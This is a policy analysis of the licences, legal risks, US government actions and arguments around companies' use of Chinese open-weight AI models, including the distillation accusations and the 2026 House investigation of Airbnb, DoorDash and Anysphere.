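MiniMax has the strictest terms in the table. Its M2.7 licence bans all commercial use of the model, including fine-tuned versions, without written permission. Ryan Lee, a MiniMax employee, wrote in the comments on the download page that some colleagues had opposed publishing the weights at all. Commenters also quote MiniMax as saying that hosts had damaged its reputation by offering poor versions of its models. Lee wrote that companies wouldn't necessarily have to pay but should get in touch.

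The employee's comment didn't reassure many users, who pointed out that only the licence text counts. One asked whether writing a commercial app with the model's help would already be commercial use. Another linked to much milder terms that had been on the page six hours before the release. A company that had planned around those terms would have had to start again, so it is safer not to rely on a licence before the weights are out.

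Developers sometimes relax their terms as well. Meta didn't let people use Llama 3's output to train other models, but has allowed it since Llama 3.1 if the new model's name starts with "Llama". IntuitionLabs, which surveyed these licences, advises users to check the terms for the exact version they plan to run. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence but has written its own terms for other models.

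The same weights can also come with different terms depending on where a user gets them. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page applies NVIDIA's own agreement in addition to Z.ai's MIT licence. Databricks, an American data company, forbids customers of its hosted Kimi models from using the models or their answers to build competing products. Moonshot's K3 licence has no such ban, so a company that wants to build such products would be better off downloading the weights.

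The House Homeland Security Committee cites the new licences as a sign that Chinese developers have started to profit from foreign users' dependence, but Amazon's licence for Ergo has the same $20 million threshold. The *LFM License* of Liquid AI, an American start-up, requires a commercial licence above $10 million, and not only from hosting companies. Mistral has used similar clauses. Chinese, American and European developers probably all want a share of the money that others earn by running their models. Nvidia can be more generous because it earns its money from chips, and NVIDIA (2026) allows commercial use and derivatives.

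Ergo's licence is stricter than Kimi's in some other ways. KIberblick reports that Amazon requires human oversight when companies use the model for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. The licence also doesn't settle whether users may train other models on Ergo's answers. A company that plans to do so would have to ask Amazon or take a legal risk.

### American risks for foreign users

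Export controls have mostly not applied to published weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open ones. The rule would also have limited the number of advanced chips that most countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, could buy. A Polish cloud company could have downloaded any open-weight model, but it might not have been able to buy enough chips to offer the model to many customers. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

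In July 2019 GitHub, an American code-sharing site similar to Hugging Face, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea because of US sanctions. Some developers lost access to their own private projects. Hugging Face is also an American company, so it would have to obey similar rules. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also requires users to comply with trade laws. A new rule could keep people from legally downloading a model, but they would still have any copies they had already downloaded.

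Companies also set their own limits. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives people living in the European Union and companies based there no rights to multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal. Meta introduced the exclusion with Llama 3.2 in 2024, blaming unpredictable European regulation. Durner documented in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that the model pages on Hugging Face blocked downloads from the EU.

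The exclusion puts European developers at a disadvantage in their own market. A company in Munich may not build a product on Llama 4, while a company in Boston may build one and, according to Meta's FAQ, sell it in Munich and even employ developers there to build it. Meta's terms therefore give European developers a reason to choose a Chinese alternative such as Qwen, whose smaller models have mostly come under the permissive Apache licence.

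American law reaches furthest into hosted services. In 2013 a US court issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft fought it up to the Supreme Court. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, and the authorities then obtained a new warrant under it. The act could also apply to prompts that a company sends to a Chinese or French model on an American cloud.

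Sanctions can interrupt the service itself. In February 2025 President Trump authorized sanctions on the International Criminal Court and imposed them on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email. How far Microsoft went is disputed, since the company says it never stopped serving the court as a whole. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product. If Khan's office had used a language model on an American cloud, it could have lost access to that too, whereas it would have kept a copy of Llama stored on its own servers.

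The K3 licence extends this American influence to a Chinese model. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks courts might treat a plain download as an exempt transfer of information. The US government could much more easily prohibit a contract between Amazon and Moonshot. A European company that uses Kimi on Bedrock therefore depends on both companies and both their governments.

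### The comparison with Huawei, ZTE and DJI

The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment and to DJI drones. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that Huawei and ZTE equipment endangered American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. DJI drones had also become common among police departments, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025.

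This fairly describes how Chinese models have spread too, since low prices and good performance explain much of their success. The comparison is weaker on what the supplier can do afterwards. A phone company needs software updates and spare parts, often from the manufacturer, for the equipment that carries its customers' calls. DJI also supplies the software for its drones. A downloaded model can work for years without contact with its developer, and if the server breaks, the owner can copy the file to another.

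The Committee thinks AI is the harder case because a model can be adapted, renamed and built into other products. An engineer can climb a phone mast and read the label on the radio, but a school that buys homework software can't see whether it contains a derivative of Qwen. The licences don't help much. The MIT licence requires a notice in copies of the model but not in an app that uses it over the internet, and Kimi's requirement to display its name applies only to very large products. A commenter on MiniMax's page gives the example of Cursor, an American programming tool that used Kimi K2.5 through the provider Fireworks and so, according to the commenter, had to follow Fireworks' terms rather than Moonshot's.

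An untraced derivative is less dangerous than an untraced Huawei radio. The worry about Huawei was that the company could listen in on a network or shut it down. Alibaba can do neither to a Qwen derivative running on a server in Ohio. The derivative may still have a political slant or a hidden behaviour from its original training, and the school's supplier should test for such problems whatever the model's origin. The comparison is therefore a better argument for making suppliers disclose which models they use than for a removal programme like the one for Huawei. Foreign governments could ask for the same disclosure about derivatives of Llama.

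### What it costs to switch

How hard it is to leave a supplier depends mostly on how much a company has built around the supplier's model. For example, a law firm might summarize contracts with DeepSeek through an inference provider, while a retailer might use a support assistant that is a version of Qwen3.8 27B it fine-tuned on 50,000 old conversations. The table gives rough guesses of how many working days each would need to switch to another model.

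| Task | Law firm | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the software and servers | 1 | 5 |
| Rewrite prompts or convert training data | 2 | 10 |
| Train and adjust the new model | 0 | 15 |
| Test it on old cases | 4 | 15 |
| Run it alongside the old model | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 55 |

To switch models, the law firm may need to change only a model name and an address in its software. Most of the work is checking that the new summaries are as good as the old ones. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes on each of 100 test contracts, this check alone takes 25 hours.

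The retailer can't move its fine-tuning to another model, because the changes to Qwen's weights make sense only inside Qwen. It has to train the new model on the same conversations. The computing for this is cheap. If each conversation has 1,000 tokens and the model goes through all of them three times, one training run takes about:

6 × 27 billion weights × 150 million tokens ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

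A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take 17 hours, which would cost about $85 at $5 an hour. Even 20 attempts would cost less than $2,000. At $600 per working day, the retailer's 55 days of work cost $33,000 and the law firm's eight days cost $4,800.

One engineer would need 11 weeks to do 55 working days of work, which is consistent with the Committee's estimate that replacing a derivative "can take months of work". But the $5 billion for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment would pay for about 150,000 migrations of this size. The 55-day estimate also assumes that the retailer still has its training data. If it deleted the conversations for privacy reasons, or bought the finished assistant from a supplier that no longer exists, it may have to spend months collecting new examples before it can start.

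Companies can keep these costs down by saving their training data and a good set of test cases, and by not building their software around one model's peculiarities. They also need enough time, which customers of DeepSeek's service didn't have when it replaced V4-Pro in September. A company with its own copy of V4-Pro could spread the work over a year.

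## Government action against Chinese models and the charge of copying

During 2026, American officials accused Chinese developers of training open-weight models on answers obtained improperly from Claude, GPT and other American models. They also worried that companies such as Airbnb were coming to depend on these models. By early December the American government had restricted its own use of DeepSeek, but a private company could still download and run any Chinese open-weight model.

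### The advisory of 8 September

The most detailed accusations appear in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they allege that six Chinese companies accessed American models through middlemen who hid where the requests came from, and collected billions of tokens in millions of exchanges. They think the Chinese government probably knew.

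| Company | Period | American models it allegedly used | Models that allegedly benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 – mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 – early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Step 4 |
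| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | GLM |

For each company, the agencies list American models, rough dates and skills such as programming or legal writing. They don't include account records, logs or matching answers, so an outsider can't check the claims. The agencies may have good reason to keep such material secret, since publishing it would show the companies how they were caught.

Some details are odd. DeepSeek's entry covers late 2024 to mid-2025, but it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025. The original R1 appeared in January 2025 and can't have been trained on output from either, though later updates to V3 could have been. Moonshot's entry includes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, whose permissive licence allowed Moonshot to run it on its own computers and train on its output. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code to write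 its own software. That may well have broken Anthropic's rules, but using a model to write software is different from training another model on its output.

The agencies call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it does not account for data they say DeepSeek obtained through distillation. DeepSeek's technical report said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research, so it is not the full cost of building the model even if DeepSeek never copied anything.

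In February, Anthropic had reported 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google had described an attack with 100,000 queries, as Uren reports. OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). These companies compete with the ones they accuse, but nobody else is better placed to count the exchanges, because they have the account records.

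Beijing rejected the advisory the next day without addressing its details. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning asked the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to its own "self-reliance", according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately answer questions from the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The companies' silence on the first day isn't an admission, but it leaves the published record with a fairly specific accusation and a general denial.

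### Broken terms, borrowed ability and safety

Officials tend to conflate the claims that Chinese labs broke the rules of American services, that their models are good because of it, and that the models are therefore unsafe. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the other two.

**Broken terms of use.** Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China and forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. A Chinese lab that collects millions of answers from Claude through false accounts breaks those terms whatever it does with the data. Several American companies separately reported such activity, and three agencies with access to intelligence agree. It seems very likely that this happened, although there is less public evidence against StepFun, for example, than against DeepSeek.

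Whether the copying amounts to theft is less clear. US copyright doesn't protect text written entirely by a machine, and the labs took the models' answers, not their weights. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks, but the agencies describe companies asking many questions through accounts they weren't supposed to have.

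**Borrowed ability.** The agencies go further and call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. A rough calculation helps here. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total is:

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

The Swiss team trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, so 32 billion would be about 0.2% of the text a large model learns from. A model can't have got most of its general knowledge from Claude's answers. But later training needs far less data. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models to reason like R1 with about 800,000 examples, a twentieth of the exchanges Anthropic counted. So Claude's answers could have taught a Chinese model a good deal about programming and reasoning, and saved its developer months of work.

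The timing also limits how much the alleged copying could have contributed to Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train the model. Going by Raschka's figures, Fable 5 became available around 9 June 2026, and Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July. Five weeks is long enough to add something at the end of training but not to build a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

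Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that copied models don't reach the full capabilities of the originals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" because they distil. That would be true of a lab that only distilled. In October, though, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is hard to explain by imitation alone. Reinforcement learning can take a model past its teacher because it rewards programs that work, whether or not another model could have written them.

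My best summary of the evidence would be that distillation probably shortened the gap but nobody has measured by how much.

 A lab could find out by training the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without them, and comparing the scores.

Kratsios also argued that distillation can strip out safeguards, Axios reports. This is plausible, because a lab that collects only answers to programming questions gets Claude's skill without the examples in which Claude refuses to help a criminal. But labs can add their own safety training afterwards, and some do. Z.ai has been accused of distilling billions of tokens by mid-2026, yet its GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking far better than DeepSeek's models had a year earlier. Finding out whether a model is safe therefore requires testing it, because how its developer got the training data is weak evidence of its safety.

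The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) accepts that any capable model without safeguards poses some dangers, but attributes the most significant ones to the Chinese political system. If that is right, a Chinese model trained without any of Claude's output would pose those dangers equally.

### From Airbnb to DoorDash

The House Select Committee on China held a hearing on 16 April 2026 called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) is the testimony Kyle Chan of Brookings gave there. Two weeks after the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, Andrew Garbarino, opened a joint investigation into American companies that use Chinese models.

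Chairmen Moolenaar and Garbarino began by investigating Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) says that the two companies' decisions threatened critical infrastructure. That claim seems overstated for Airbnb, whose decision concerned customer service on a holiday rental site.

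In their letter to Airbnb, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee accused the company of "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". They asked which Chinese models Airbnb used, where the models ran, what data they processed and whether anyone had checked the weights for backdoors. These questions were sensible, but the reasoning that preceded them was weaker. The chairmen cited tests of DeepSeek-R1 and concluded that Alibaba's Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities" because the same Chinese content rules apply to it. They also cited a Cisco test in which R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed to block 96% of them in the same test.

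The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the chairmen's summer letter to DoorDash, which acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheap and easy to customize, and to avoid relying on a few closed suppliers. The chairmen now wanted better American open-weight models, together with safeguards for sensitive uses. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who still dismissed the letter as political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

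All three companies provided documents and briefed the committees' staff, and the results are more ordinary than the letters suggested.

Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it hosts its few Chinese models with approved American providers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The committees agreed that this arrangement substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China.

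**DoorDash** had tried models from at least six Chinese developers and put 25 model families into what it called non-trivial use, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. That sounds like a lot of families, but the minimum it implies is small:

25 × $5,000 = $125,000

The real total may be much higher. DoorDash said it could replace most of these models almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months. That is more than twice the 55 working days guessed earlier for the retailer with a fine-tuned assistant, so replacing a deeply integrated model can evidently take longer than that example assumed.

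**Anysphere** sold its model, Composer 2, under its own name. According to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026), the company advertised performance close to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost when it released the model in March, and only later disclosed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi. An outside developer had identified the base model first. This is the most worrying of the three cases for a buyer, because a company that banned its programmers from using Chinese models could have been paying for one without knowing.

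Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to a Chinese developer and had no contract with one. A government that looks only at payments would therefore miss their use of Chinese models.

### The report of 20 November

The committees published their conclusions on 20 November. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation in the parts it reviewed that any of the three companies had broken a law. The committees reached five main findings:

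| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track | 41% of downloads on the leading platform over a year; the three companies |
| Companies choose them for cost, customization and near-frontier performance, and the US lacks a competitive alternative | Best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones |
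| Much of China's apparent progress comes from American models, and American firms also sell training data to Chinese labs | The September advisory; a Forbes report of about $500 million a year in data sales |
| China uses open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent, and has begun to make money from it | State plans and funding; new licence terms |
| The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them | GLM-5.3's hacking ability; safeguards removed for about $4,400 |

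The third finding relies on the advisory and has the same weaknesses. To support the fourth, the House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommend combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". So some people in China do think about dependence this way. The quotation doesn't establish that Moonshot or Alibaba publishes weights for that reason, and both companies have commercial reasons that would be enough on their own.

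The second finding matters most for what Congress should do, and it complicates the case for a quick ban. In the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the chairmen concluded that American developers had no open-weight model to offer at the price and performance the market demands. They asked whether American companies were being forced to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, and found that the companies largely were.

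Airbnb's summaries give an idea of how much money is involved. Suppose each case takes 2,000 tokens to read and 200 to write. That makes 500 million tokens read and 50 million written every day. At Amazon's price for Ergo, and at twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's price for Claude Opus 5.5, the daily cost is:

Ergo: 500 × $1 + 50 × $3 = $650

Claude Opus 5.5: 500 × $4 + 50 × $20 = $3,000

The difference is about $860,000 a year, which is negligible for Airbnb, a company with revenue of over $11 billion. Airbnb probably cares at least as much about speed and about being able to train the model on its own cases. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap". Anysphere, by contrast, pays for every programming task its customers run, and the American labs that could supply it with a closed model also sell coding agents that compete with Cursor. An open-weight base model lets it avoid depending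 on these competitors, and in March 2026 the best such models were Chinese.

Part of the finding is now out of date. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the report, and Inkling 2 Mini already matched Qwen's best laptop model. A company with Airbnb's needs can probably find a suitable American model now, but the strongest open-weight coding model is still not American.

The committees made 12 recommendations. They want an American open-weight initiative. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, it would include access to federal computing resources and an instruction to agencies to use the resulting products. The committees also propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would have exposed Composer 2's origin. They would keep Chinese models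 out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies to ignore security whenever the cheaper product saves them money. None of the committees' main proposals would stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer guests' questions.

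The chairmen also note that the Chinese military has asked for DeepSeek and other Chinese models in tenders, and that American companies use some of the same model families. This is weak evidence against the models, since anyone can download them, and Chinese military researchers have built on Meta's Llama too.

### What different restrictions cover

Newspapers often write that a country has "banned DeepSeek", which can mean anything from removing an app to making it illegal to possess the model's weights. The difference matters to people who run the weights on their own servers.

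| What the rule covers | Example | Can a private company still run the weights itself? |
|---|---|---|
| App or hosted service | Italy and South Korea, early 2025 | Yes |
| Government devices and systems | Australia, Taiwan and Texas, 2025 | Yes |
| Work for government customers | House proposal, 2026 | Yes, for other work |
| Critical infrastructure | House proposal, 2026 | Not for high-risk functions |
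| Disclosure | Treasury and White House discussions, 2026 | Yes, if it tells the public |
| The weights | Hawley bill, 2025 | No |

In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company failed to explain properly how it handled that data. South Korea stopped new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April. Both regulators were concerned with data sent to DeepSeek, so restricting the service suited the problem.

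In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products, and the government banned them from public administration. The agency exempted open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. Other governments' rules were less precise. A ministry that bans "DeepSeek products" to protect its data may unintentionally forbid an offline copy that sends no data.

Rules for contractors restrict more of what private companies do. Under the House proposal, an engineering firm couldn't use Qwen to write a report for the Navy, but it could use Qwen in a chatbot for its commercial customers. The firm would need to know which models are in the software it buys, so the bill of materials would have to come first. The Department of Homeland Security's October order on DeepSeek in civilian procurement raised a similar problem, because it was unclear at first which models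 built with DeepSeek's help the order covered.

The lightest proposal is to make companies disclose that they use Chinese models. In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies like Airbnb to do this on their websites. Officials hoped this would discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing, according to The Jerusalem Post, and it wasn't clear how much support the idea had. The story appeared the day before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would also publicize the risks of Chinese models, and would promote American open ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If such a notice only names a country, customers may learn less from it than from a short statement of which model the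 company runs, on whose servers and with what data.

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List, and says this would effectively block American access to their technology. But Z.ai is already on the list and Americans can still download its GLM-5.3 model, which suggests that listing a lab does not effectively block access.

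China's restrictions on foreign AI apply mainly to services. Its 2023 rules let the authorities block a foreign service that doesn't comply with Chinese content requirements, and no foreign chatbot can legally open to the general public there without official approval. OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude Chinese users, so both governments' policies and the companies' own decisions keep ChatGPT and Claude out of the country. Chinese consumers have much less choice of foreign AI services than Americans do. However, China hasn't tried to stop its engineers from possessing foreign weights, and Chinese labs built openly on Llama. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies were supposed to base public services on models registered with the authorities. A Chinese factory could therefore use Llama internally, but a company that wanted to offer it to consumers had to go through the regulator first.

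### Why published weights are hard to ban

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that came close to a real ban. It would have prohibited importing AI technology developed in China, and its wording was broad enough to cover downloading DeepSeek's weights. Congress didn't pass it.

A president who wanted to do the same without Congress would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the government to block many dealings with foreign countries. But the act exempts imports of "information or informational materials" in any format. In 2020, federal judges relied on this exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A freely downloadable file of weights seems at least as much like information as a video app does, although a court might decide that it is closer to a machine.

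Congress could remove the exemption, but any restriction would still have to comply with the First Amendment. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech. Courts haven't settled whether weights have the same protection. The government could argue that they don't, because people can read source code but not weights.

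It would also cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. The Court relied mainly on the amount of data that TikTok collected from its 170 million American users. That reasoning would apply well to DeepSeek's app but poorly to a self-hosted model, because DeepSeek never sees what users type into a model they host themselves.

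The government can restrict companies more easily than it can restrict model files that people have already downloaded. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States or updating copies already there. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so customers had to switch to other products. By contrast, an old copy of Qwen keeps working without them. But officials could forbid American cloud providers from hosting Chinese models or signing revenue-sharing contracts with their developers. Most small companies would then lose access to Kimi K3.1 Pro because they can't afford the hardware to run it, while large companies and well-funded criminals could still use it.

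Enforcement against everyone else would be difficult. Thousands of people already have copies, including many outside the United States, and they can share them by any method that carries large files. A criminal planning to attack a bank would keep DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash even if Congress banned it. Security teams that obey the law would lose it, along with the models that help them analyse malicious code.

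Lawmakers would also have to define "Chinese model." If the ban covers only weights that a Chinese company published, Anysphere could train Kimi a little further and release the result under another name. If it covers every derivative, it would include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which is mostly Meta's work. If it covers any model trained on a Chinese model's answers, it may include Nvidia's Nemotron, one of the American alternatives that the committees want companies to use.

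## Whether criticism of one side favours the other

A ban on Chinese weights would push American companies towards American models, so critics of Chinese models often face the charge that they are promoting American ones. In July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering such a ban, some people accused Anthropic of wanting one to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), writing that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Whether criticism of one side helps the other depends on what the critic claims and what other models the listener could use.

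### From a fault to a switch

The suspicion rests on an argument like this:

1. The practical choice is between Chinese and American models.
2. A criticism of one country's models is a reason to stop using them.
3. Anyone who stops using them has to take the other country's.
4. So the criticism supports a switch only if the other country's models do better on the same test.

A company that wants the strongest model it can run on its own servers has little choice beyond Chinese and American models. Most other users can also pay for a closed service or use a model from Mistral or Abu Dhabi. The best closed services are American, though, so they help people leaving Chinese models more than people leaving American ones.

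Derivatives complicate the choice because a model's country of origin doesn't always determine its faults. Perplexity trained most of the political refusals out of DeepSeek-R1, while DeepSeek's version of Llama, an American model, has Chinese biases. A user can therefore switch to a model from the other country and still have the same fault, or avoid it by using a derivative of the original model.

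Users can also choose no model at all. A court that finds every model invents citations can keep having its clerks do the research. Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, describes the false dilemma, the error of treating two incompatible options as the only ones. Her example is the claim that governments had to choose between saving lives and saving the economy during the pandemic.

Many criticisms are also reasons to change how one uses a model, for instance by self-hosting it, rather than to stop using it. A model's political slant hardly matters to a firm that uses it only to sort invoices.

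The comparison in the last step is the part that people most often skip. Saying that a model has a fault is different from saying that another model is better. If f(A) is how often model A fails a test, the two claims are:

A has a fault: f(A) is higher than the user can accept

B is better on this test: f(B) is lower than f(A)

CrowdStrike's finding that R1 often wrote vulnerable code supports the first claim but gives a buyer no information about Amazon's Ergo. In the Cisco test that the House chairmen cited, R1 and Llama 3.1 405B both failed almost every time, so they shared the fault and differed little. CAISI's jailbreak test, in which DeepSeek did far worse than the American models, supports both claims.

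Whether criticism favours the other side also depends on who reads it. DeepSeek's engineers need to know what is wrong with R1. They aren't choosing between R1 and Ergo, so the criticism is just as useful to them if Ergo turns out to be worse.

### A hospital with three options

Even a clear result on one test isn't enough to decide which model to use, because switching models changes all the other risks too. Suppose a hospital in Kenya wants a model to summarize patient records and scores three options for risk, from 0 (none) to 10 (very high). The numbers in this example are invented.

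| Risk | Chinese open-weight model on its own server | American open-weight model on its own server | American closed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data reaching outsiders | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Errors in the summaries | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Loss of access or worse terms | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Hijacking by a malicious document | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The closed service gets a 7 for loss of access because its developer or the American government could cut the hospital off. This is plausible, since *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Washington pulled Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 in June 2026.

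The hospital then decides how much each risk matters, using weights that add up to 1. If it cares most about privacy, the Chinese model's total is:

0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.8

| Main concern | Weights (data, errors, access, hijacking) | Chinese open-weight | American open-weight | American closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | **2.8** | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Security | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 4.2 | **3.4** | 4.0 |
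| Accuracy | 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 | **3.0** |

The scores never change, but each option comes out best under one way of weighting them. An American salesman could talk to the hospital only about hijacking, and a Chinese one only about losing access, without either saying anything false.

Suppose a security company finds the Chinese model easier to hijack than the hospital thought, which raises that score from 6 to 8. A hospital that cares most about privacy still prefers the Chinese model, by 3.0 to 3.1. Hospitals with the other two sets of weights weren't going to choose it anyway. The criticism is correct and important, but it doesn't change any of these hospitals' choices.

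The company then tests the American open-weight model and finds the same problem, so that model's score rises from 4 to 6. For a hospital that cares most about security, the totals are now 5.2 for the Chinese model, 4.4 for the American one and 4.0 for the closed service, which becomes the best option. A fault that both countries' open-weight models share can still change a decision.

The table leaves out benefits. If doctors keep writing the summaries themselves, the hospital might score that at 1 for data, 5 for errors and 0 for the other two risks. With the privacy weights, the total is 1.4, half the best model's total. The hospital would use a model only if the hours it saves are worth the extra risk.

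### "The other side does it too"

Philosophers call this reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and it is now often called whataboutism. The Conversation's *What about 'whataboutism'?* gives an early example from Plato's *Gorgias*. Socrates accuses Callicles of not saying what he thinks, and Callicles answers that Socrates sometimes does the same. Socrates replies that, if so, he is just as bad as Callicles.

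*Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) discusses a father who smokes and tells his son not to. Smoking is harmful whether or not the father does it, but his habit gives the son a reason to doubt that his father means what he says. That doubt matters if the son has no other evidence that smoking is harmful.

Aikin adds that the father is a hypocrite only if he smokes regularly around the time he gives the advice and his circumstances are similar to his son's. A father who sends a small child to bed at 7:30 and stays up later himself isn't a hypocrite, because adults need less sleep.

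Suppose an American official publishes evidence that DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese government's views, and someone replies that American models repeat the State Department's. Even if the reply is true, it doesn't weaken the evidence about DeepSeek. The reply would be relevant if the official had also claimed that American models are less biased, or if the official had offered no evidence and asked people to trust the government.

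The reply can also expose unequal treatment. Bowell imagines a boy called Billy whose father won't let him go to football until he tidies his room. Billy asks why his brother, whose room is just as bad, was allowed out. He may be right that his father is unfair, but his room is still a mess. Similarly, "What about Llama?" was a good question to put to the House chairmen because it showed that they had applied the Cisco test to only one side, but R1 had still failed the test.

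Sometimes the reply helps the critic. Aikin calls this "tu quoque judo" and gives the example of Al Gore, who campaigns against carbon emissions but travels by plane. If even Gore can't avoid flying, that is evidence of how much the economy depends on fossil fuels. Similarly, pointing out that Nvidia relied on DeepSeek's models to train Nemotron supports American worries about dependence on Chinese models, because it suggests that the dependence is real.

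Chow and Levin (2024), in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, ran two survey experiments with 2,452 and 3,200 American adults. When a foreign country answered American criticism by pointing to similar American behaviour, people became less willing to support the criticism or a punishment. It made no difference whether the country was friendly or hostile, and rebuttals by American officials didn't reliably undo the effect. The effect was weaker when the American misdeed was long ago or of a different kind, so people seem to apply conditions a little like Aikin's.

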